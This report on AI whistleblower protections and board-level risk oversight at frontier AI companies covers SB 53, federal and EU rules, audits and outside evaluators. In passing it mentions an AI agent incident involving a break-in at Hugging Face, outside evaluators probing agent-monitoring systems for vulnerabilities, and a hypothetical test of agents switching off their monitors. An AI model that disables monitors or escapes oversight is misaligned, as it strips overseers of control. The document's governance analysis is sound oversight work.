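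- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

Neither the images Jones found at Microsoft nor Meta's romantic chatbots for teenagers would qualify, because products like these can harm many people, but only one at a time.

SB 53 also protects employees who disclose that the company has broken the law's own rules, for example by ignoring its own safety framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. These employees do not have to show that anyone is in danger. For both kinds of disclosure, "reasonable cause to believe" is enough, so the law protects an employee who turns out to be wrong.

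Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists, outside safety organizations, or directors. A lawyer could argue that the board has authority over everyone in the company, but an employee who sends a memo to two directors, as Aschenbrenner did, can't be certain that SB 53 protects the disclosure.

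Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous channel through which warnings are supposed to reach directors. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must then tell the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them. These rules improve on the system Jones used at Microsoft, where by his account nobody promised a reply.

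But a quarter is a long time in AI development. If an employee had reported the suspicious agent activity that OpenAI's staff noticed in late June 2026, the company could lawfully have waited until September to show the directors the report, after the July break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 also does not require directors to discuss or answer the reports they receive.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, SB 53 lifts the company's duty to share it with that person. Sutskever wanted this confidentiality in 2023, when he kept his memos from Altman and Brockman. However, the company can still show the report to the accused, and the people running the reporting channel may work for that executive. SB 53 also would not have covered most of Sutskever's complaints, because they were about dishonesty and mismanagement rather than catastrophic risk.

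An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay their legal fees. The court can also block a dismissal while the case continues, and in deciding whether to block it, the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence. SB 53's fines, which only the attorney general can seek, do not apply to retaliation.

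Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to California's AI bill narrowed who was eligible for whistleblower protection and weakened the bill's safeguards. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts the governor convened, says that wider coverage may improve accountability, but that companies might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for outsiders. That is a weak reason to exclude contractors who already work alongside the safety staff, since they could use the same channel.

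In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies remind employees of their rights. The reminders may matter a good deal if AI staff know as little about their reporting channels as AIWI's interviews suggest.

### Three employees and one skipped test

Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires a full test of whether its agents can break out of a sealed environment. Executives decide to run only half of the test to meet a launch date. An evaluator, a product manager and a contractor all find out.

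As a covered employee, the safety evaluator can tell her manager or the attorney general that the company is breaking its own framework, and she does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. If the company instead runs the full test, and she finds the result alarming but her managers do not, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not be enough by itself, since nobody has suggested that it killed anyone or destroyed $1 billion of property. She would have to explain why something much worse could follow.

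The product manager's job is to launch the model, so he is not a covered employee. He can still report the skipped test, because an older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, and SB 53 leaves it in place. But if the company runs the full test and he finds the result alarming, neither law clearly protects him. He also has no legal right to use the anonymous channel, though the company could let him. He might tell the evaluator, who could then report his concern, but her protection would not extend to him.

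The contractor works for an outside firm that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He may understand the danger as well as the evaluator does, but SB 53 covers only employees. California courts treat some nominal contractors as employees, so he could argue that he counts as an employee, but he would have to win that argument before a judge considered his warning. The developer could also decline to renew his contract, which companies often do for ordinary reasons.

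### Federal, New York and European protection

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, security flaws that could let outsiders steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Whistleblowers would have six years to bring a claim. Like SB 53, the bill offers them no reward.

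In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to introduce the protections again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the whistleblower bill could still pass because it has had support from both parties.

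The table compares these protections as they stood in late 2026.

| Law | Status | Who may report | To whom | Is a danger that breaks no law enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Managers, certain colleagues, the attorney general, federal authorities | Yes, if catastrophic |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Current and former employees, and probably contractors | The company or the government | Yes, if substantial and specific and the company has not responded properly |
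| New York's general labor law | In force | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A supervisor or public body | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| EU whistleblower directive | Applied to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff | The company, an authority or, in limited cases, the public | No, but the AI Act makes some dangers a legal matter |

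Legal 500 lists contractors among the people the federal bill covers, but Sayidali and colleagues describe them as an addition in the version for the defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, consider the federal bill's standard of "substantial and specific" danger much better suited to AI than California's threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not learn of them.

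New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly covers companies' safety rules and incident reports to the state. It has no employee provisions like SB 53's, but these are less necessary in New York because the state's general labor law has, since 2022, protected employees of any company who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The product manager and the contractor would probably be better off in New York than in California.

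The EU's whistleblower directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An employee who thinks a company is neglecting such a risk can therefore report a possible breach, while an American colleague might have only a difference of opinion to report. The directive also covers contractors. Its main weakness here is that most frontier research takes place in the United States, and a researcher in San Francisco may be unable to rely on a European employment right.

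Congress could also weaken California's protections. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. SB 53's anonymous channel might survive, but many of the acts that employees can report through it would no longer be violations. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was revising it in November to let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

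### Proving why someone lost a job

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, and a dismissal nearly always has another possible explanation. OpenAI cited a leak in Aschenbrenner's case and the mishandling of sensitive information in October 2026. The employees dispute these reasons, but they can't know their managers' motives, and the company has most of the documents.

SB 53 divides the burden of proof between the employee and the company. Suppose an evaluator reports a skipped test to the attorney general in March, and in May the company dismisses her for discussing work on an unapproved messaging app. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The timing helps her, and so would an angry email from her manager or evidence that colleagues who used the same app kept their jobs. If she succeeds, the company must show by clear and convincing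 evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It might do so by proving that it had dismissed everyone else who used the app.

In many other employment cases, the employee has to prove that she would still have her job if she had not complained, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under SB 53, once she has shown that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company loses if the evidence on whether it would have dismissed her anyway is evenly balanced. Sarbanes-Oxley divides the burden of proof similarly, and in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under it does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The European directive also requires the employer to justify the dismissal once the employee has shown that she reported a breach and suffered harm.

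These rules help most with a dismissal, which has a date and a stated reason, and less with the subtle consequences that AIWI's interviewee expected. A manager can give a researcher less computing power, leave her out of meetings about the next model or move her to a dull project, and each decision will look like ordinary management.

An anonymous report is safer at first, because a company can't deliberately punish a person it hasn't identified. But if managers guess who sent it and dismiss her for something else, she will have to prove they knew the report was hers. A dated copy of the report would help, if she can keep one without breaking a rule on confidential files. An employee who reports under her own name is more exposed but has much better evidence of what managers knew.

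### Trade secrets and what a company may keep private

Companies have good reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a new training method from a leaked memo, and, as Achiam argued against the "Right to Warn" letter, disclosing a frontier company's secrets can itself be dangerous. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from examining AI systems, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests whistleblowing as one answer to that problem.

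American law lets employees disclose trade secrets to a few people who must handle them carefully. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to an employee or contractor who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosure to a journalist or an outside safety researcher. It also requires a suspected violation, so it leaves out dangers that are lawful. An evaluator who sends the attorney general a secret document about a catastrophic but lawful risk has SB 53's protection against retaliation, but she cannot be sure of the federal immunity. She would be wise to see a lawyer first and, if she can, to describe the danger without the design details.

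SB 53 partly protects a company's secrets after an employee reports to the state. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor cannot use that law to obtain them. The attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. These limits weaken a company's argument that it must forbid all outside disclosure to protect itself.

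Whistleblower laws do not let employees share internal information with anyone they like. A company may still dismiss an evaluator who posts its model designs online, even if she believes she is preventing a disaster. It may also require staff to get permission before showing internal documents to outside safety organizations, which SB 53 does not list as recipients. Such organizations are now involved in much of the work of checking frontier models, but an employee may be safer reporting a problem to the attorney general than discussing it with the outside expert best able to understand it.

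From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the reports received from covered employees. If the first year's information shows very few reports, outsiders will find the number as hard to interpret as Boeing's directors found the fall in Speak Up reports.

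## Proposals to give risk a formal hearing at board level

Whistleblower laws can protect an employee who raises a warning, but they do not make directors consider it. Banks and other high-risk businesses have long had procedures for reporting risks to their directors, and researchers have proposed similar procedures for AI companies. In late 2025, few AI companies had committed to many of these proposals.

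### What companies had promised by late 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider." The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The table shows the companies' scores for structures that could bring a warning to directors or check how executives handled it.

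| What the framework should describe | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine companies at 10% or below |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Microsoft, G42 and Cohere 25%; eight companies at 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risks | Microsoft, 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%; seven companies at 0% |
| Outside audit or review | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%; OpenAI 50% |
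| Safe ways for staff to speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Microsoft and xAI 75%; OpenAI 25% |

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored well on the board committee criterion because their frameworks gave directors a clear way to check and overrule management. OpenAI's committee could review decisions and demand reports, and the full board could "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action." Naver gave the final decision to its board or its risk management committee. Anthropic sent its board the reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, but had no designated risk committee.

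These scores cover only published documents, so a company could score badly because it keeps good procedures private, or score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. The researchers also checked only whether a framework described a procedure, not whether it was good, so a committee that approved everything could still earn 90%. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that came third overall.

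If a company adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had published for each governance criterion, it would score 75% for governance, while the median score was 20%. The gap was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas measuring the risks of frontier AI may need methods that nobody has developed yet. If so, most companies lacked these governance structures because they had not chosen to adopt them.

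Some of the scores are now out of date. The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic's board now also has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 and said in August that it would rewrite the first. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both lost points for vaguer wording. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside teams test its safeguards. By that August, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications.

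### Risk committees, risk officers and the three lines of defence

A board risk committee is a small group of directors, ideally all independent. Before a release, safety staff send it test results and unresolved objections, and it questions both the staff and the executives. If the committee can only advise, the full board has to vote to stop the release. If it has a right of approval, as OpenAI's does, the company can't go ahead until the committee agrees. Either kind of committee can fail because executives write its briefing papers. Directors who get a two-page summary the night before a launch will probably approve the launch. They need the safety team's own report, any dissent in the dissenter's words, and time alone with the people who ran the tests.

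A chief risk officer is an executive who runs no product, collects warnings from across the company and can take them to the directors without the chief executive's permission. The officer usually can't stop a release alone, but can make sure the directors know about a dispute before they decide. This works only if the chief executive can't freely dismiss the officer or cut their pay. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, says he warned its directors that the bank was growing dangerously fast. HBOS dismissed him in 2004 and needed a rescue in 2008. The bank said an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG, which was also its auditor, had found no merit in his allegations.

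Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions to train and release models and also oversaw the company's compliance with its framework. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. Someone who has approved a launch is badly placed to tell directors that it was a mistake. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the job of challenging executives, but the company's framework lets its leaders decide without the group.

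Many banks divide responsibility for risk under a model called the three lines of defence. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance staff set limits and challenge those people's decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. At an AI company, the team training a model would run the required tests, the chief risk officer's staff would decide whether the results met the company's standard, and auditors would check that both had done their jobs.

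The model can also encourage complacency, because each group may assume that another will catch the problem. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money. A safety team at an AI company would have the same difficulty if product managers could overrule it without telling anyone.

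### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, was among the first to argue that frontier AI companies need one. Outside organizations already test models for dangerous capabilities, but there is little sign that anyone checks whether a company as a whole manages its risks as it claims to.

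Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how it could work. The chief audit executive identifies the company's largest risks and proposes a plan of what to check over the coming months. The board approves the plan, the auditors gather evidence, and their findings go back to the board. They don't normally have the power to stop a release. They might examine three things:

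- **the model**, including whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves
- **the systems around it**, such as the security of the weights and the monitoring of agents
- **the governance**, including who can overrule a safety objection and whether such objections reach the directors

Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly. Auditing the governance is cheap and causes little delay, because the rules change slowly and auditors already know how to examine them. It would also be the most useful way to check how a company handles internal warnings. For every objection safety staff raised in the past year, an auditor could find out who received it, what they decided and whether they carried out the decision.

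Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so an annual audit could report on a model that the company had already replaced. The researchers favor checking different things at different intervals, with a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. Someone has to decide how much the specialists may see, since access to code and logs improves the audit but increases the risk of a leak.

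Schuett also noted that audits can slow releases, that few auditors understand frontier AI, and that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founders. A founder who controls most of the votes can replace the directors the auditor reports to.

### An ombudsperson

An ombudsperson is a neutral official whom employees can consult in confidence. The ombudsperson can explain the ways to raise a concern, take it to a director without naming the employee, and tell the board when several people have independently raised the same problem. Most ombudspersons cannot order an investigation or stop a release, so their influence depends on whether directors respond to them.

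An ombudsperson would suit employees who are unsure whether their concern is serious enough for a formal report. But telling an ombudsperson does not usually count as notifying the company, so an employee who is later fired may struggle to prove that her managers knew about her concern. The role also fails if the ombudsperson works for the legal department or lacks the technical help to tell a serious warning from a misunderstanding.

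### Outside evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's own staff have missed. METR's *Updates* describes two such exercises in 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and also found a number of vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) updated its review of the February 2026 report in anticipation of changes Anthropic would make to the text.

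In October, Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public without revealing what the company removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

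These terms followed a dispute over who would control the findings. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence." Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

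The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much evaluators depend on the company's cooperation. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that worry about deterring other companies from inviting evaluators after a serious incident had influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions. Evaluators can therefore soften a report without the company asking them to.

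UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. However, bank inspectors work for an authority that can demand documents and punish the bank, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR also cannot examine the model's architecture, which was central to the OpenAI researchers' concerns about monitoring.

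Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews may matter as much as access to the computers, now that OpenAI has dismissed the employee who had been its contact for METR. Evaluators would also be more useful to directors if they could meet the board's safety committee without executives present. The terms Reuters describes cover publication and access to systems, but not meetings with the board.

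### One warning in two companies

Suppose a company's framework requires a ten-day, 400-run test of whether a new model's agents will switch off the software that monitors them. The company may release the model only if the results show that fewer than 1% of runs end in failure. As the launch approaches, the head of product stops the test after four days and 160 runs, none of which ended in failure.

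A model that fails in 1% of runs has about a 20% chance of getting through 160 independent runs without a failure, and about a 2% chance of getting through 400. The evaluator who ran the test thinks that the model is probably safe but that the company hasn't shown it.

In a company with no special structures, she tells her manager, who agrees and speaks to the head of product. The head of product replies that the company can watch for problems after the launch. The directors read in their briefing paper that the model completed safety testing without a failure. They see no reason to ask how many runs the testing included, and the model launches on time. If the agents later disable the monitor, the directors can truthfully say that nobody warned them.

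The second company has an internal auditor and a safety committee of independent directors. Under its rules, anyone may send the committee a note about a shortened test, and the committee must reply in writing, with reasons, before the launch can go ahead. The evaluator writes half a page giving the two percentages. The head of product adds his response but cannot change what she wrote. Two days later, the committee holds a call with both of them.

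The directors could order the remaining 240 runs, which would take six days. They could allow a release to a few customers in the meantime, or decide that other evidence makes the full test unnecessary. The evaluator learns the reasons for their decision and can point out the mistake if she thinks they have misunderstood the figures. The directors also know that an investigator may later read their reasons.

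The auditor provides a second chance to catch the problem. When she compares the test logs with the framework, she will find 160 runs instead of the required 400, even if the evaluator was too frightened to write. She can also check that the extra runs took place. But if she visits only once a year, she may not discover the shortfall until months after the launch.

The second company could still make a bad decision. The committee might side with the head of product for weak reasons, and the evaluator would have nobody else inside the company to appeal to. Executives could also persuade the board to lower the requirement to 160 runs before the next launch. A 160-run test would then comply, and an auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong. The committee should therefore have to approve any weakening of the framework, and the company should publish its reasons.

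### What the law requires and what companies have only promised

Governments have begun to ask for some of these structures, though only some of the requirements are legally binding.

| Measure | Legal force | Outside check | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding; signing the code is optional | Company may use internal or outside assurance | Receives assessments of how well the company manages systemic risk |
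| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Receives quarterly summaries of employees' reports |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Independent auditor or evaluator | An independent committee oversees controls and receives reports |

Companies can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, but they may choose another way to do so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, apply from August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

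Commitment 8 of the safety chapter covers responsibility for risk. Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must decide and record who assesses its systems for finding and reducing systemic risks, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The signatory must therefore decide who informs the board, but it has a lot of freedom in choosing and can give the work to internal auditors or an outside firm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, also includes adequate resources and a healthy risk culture under the same heading.

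Illinois's law is more specific. From January 1, 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. Like California's SB 53, the law also provides for an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who uses it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

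Developers in Illinois must follow their published frameworks, so an auditor there should object to a test that stopped after 160 of 400 required runs. The auditor would have less reason to object if the framework had required only 160. Congress could also eliminate the audits before they begin by passing the FRONTIER Act in its original form.

The White House accord covers the most structures but has the least legal force. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Microsoft did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. It will also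 "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's arrangement is close to the three lines of defence with a board committee on top. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or standard testing method, and the quoted commitments do not give the committee power to stop a release. Trump called the accord "morally binding." The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the steps into law. For now, a company that ignored them would risk embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled investors.

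OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord two days before the company dismissed its three safety researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, cites the dismissals as evidence that a company under a voluntary system will share what it likes and hide the rest. The writers support AI whistleblowers and take the researchers' side in a dispute that outsiders cannot settle. OpenAI's other incidents are firmer evidence. The company kept at least one of them quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

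### Would these structures work?

Sceptics expect the committees to produce little more than paperwork. Boeing's committee lends this view some support, since it met regularly while the false certifications at the factory continued. A committee is more likely to achieve something if it keeps each problem on its agenda until someone independent confirms that the company has fixed it. METR's exercises are encouraging because finding a way past a monitoring system gives engineers a specific flaw to fix. A board could have the same attack repeated three months later to see whether it still works.

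Many directors also lack the expertise to judge a frontier model. They need far less of it to check whether a required test took place or who overruled an objection than to decide whether 160 runs are enough. OpenAI's committee includes two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. The two members of Anthropic's committee come from the drug industry and government, though the head of a drug company should be familiar with the temptation to stop a trial early. A committee without specialists could hire its own advisers if it had a budget that the chief executive did not control.

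The objection that companies pay their own auditors is harder to answer. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. At listed American companies, the board's audit committee hires the financial auditor, and a safety committee could do the same for AI audits. A regulator could also assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so offending a company wouldn't threaten its funding, but it can't evaluate a model the company won't let it use.

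Auditors would not replace employees as a source of warnings. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed more corporate frauds than auditors did, and financial auditors have had far longer than AI auditors to develop their methods.

Companies also fear that delay will help their rivals. The six days in the example are about 5% of the 110 days between major releases, and most warnings would cause less delay, because the committee could investigate them without stopping anything. But if a test revealed a danger that nobody knew how to fix, the delay could last months, and a less careful company might take the lead. An auditor cannot remove that risk, and a director might reasonably consider it.

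But competition is also a reason to make the requirements apply to everyone. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have already released. If each company accepts slightly more risk because the others have, standards can fall across the industry even though nobody chose the final level. A law that requires the same audit of every large developer reduces the advantage of skipping it. Illinois can impose an audit only on companies within its jurisdiction, and a voluntary accord cannot bind a company that decides to leave.
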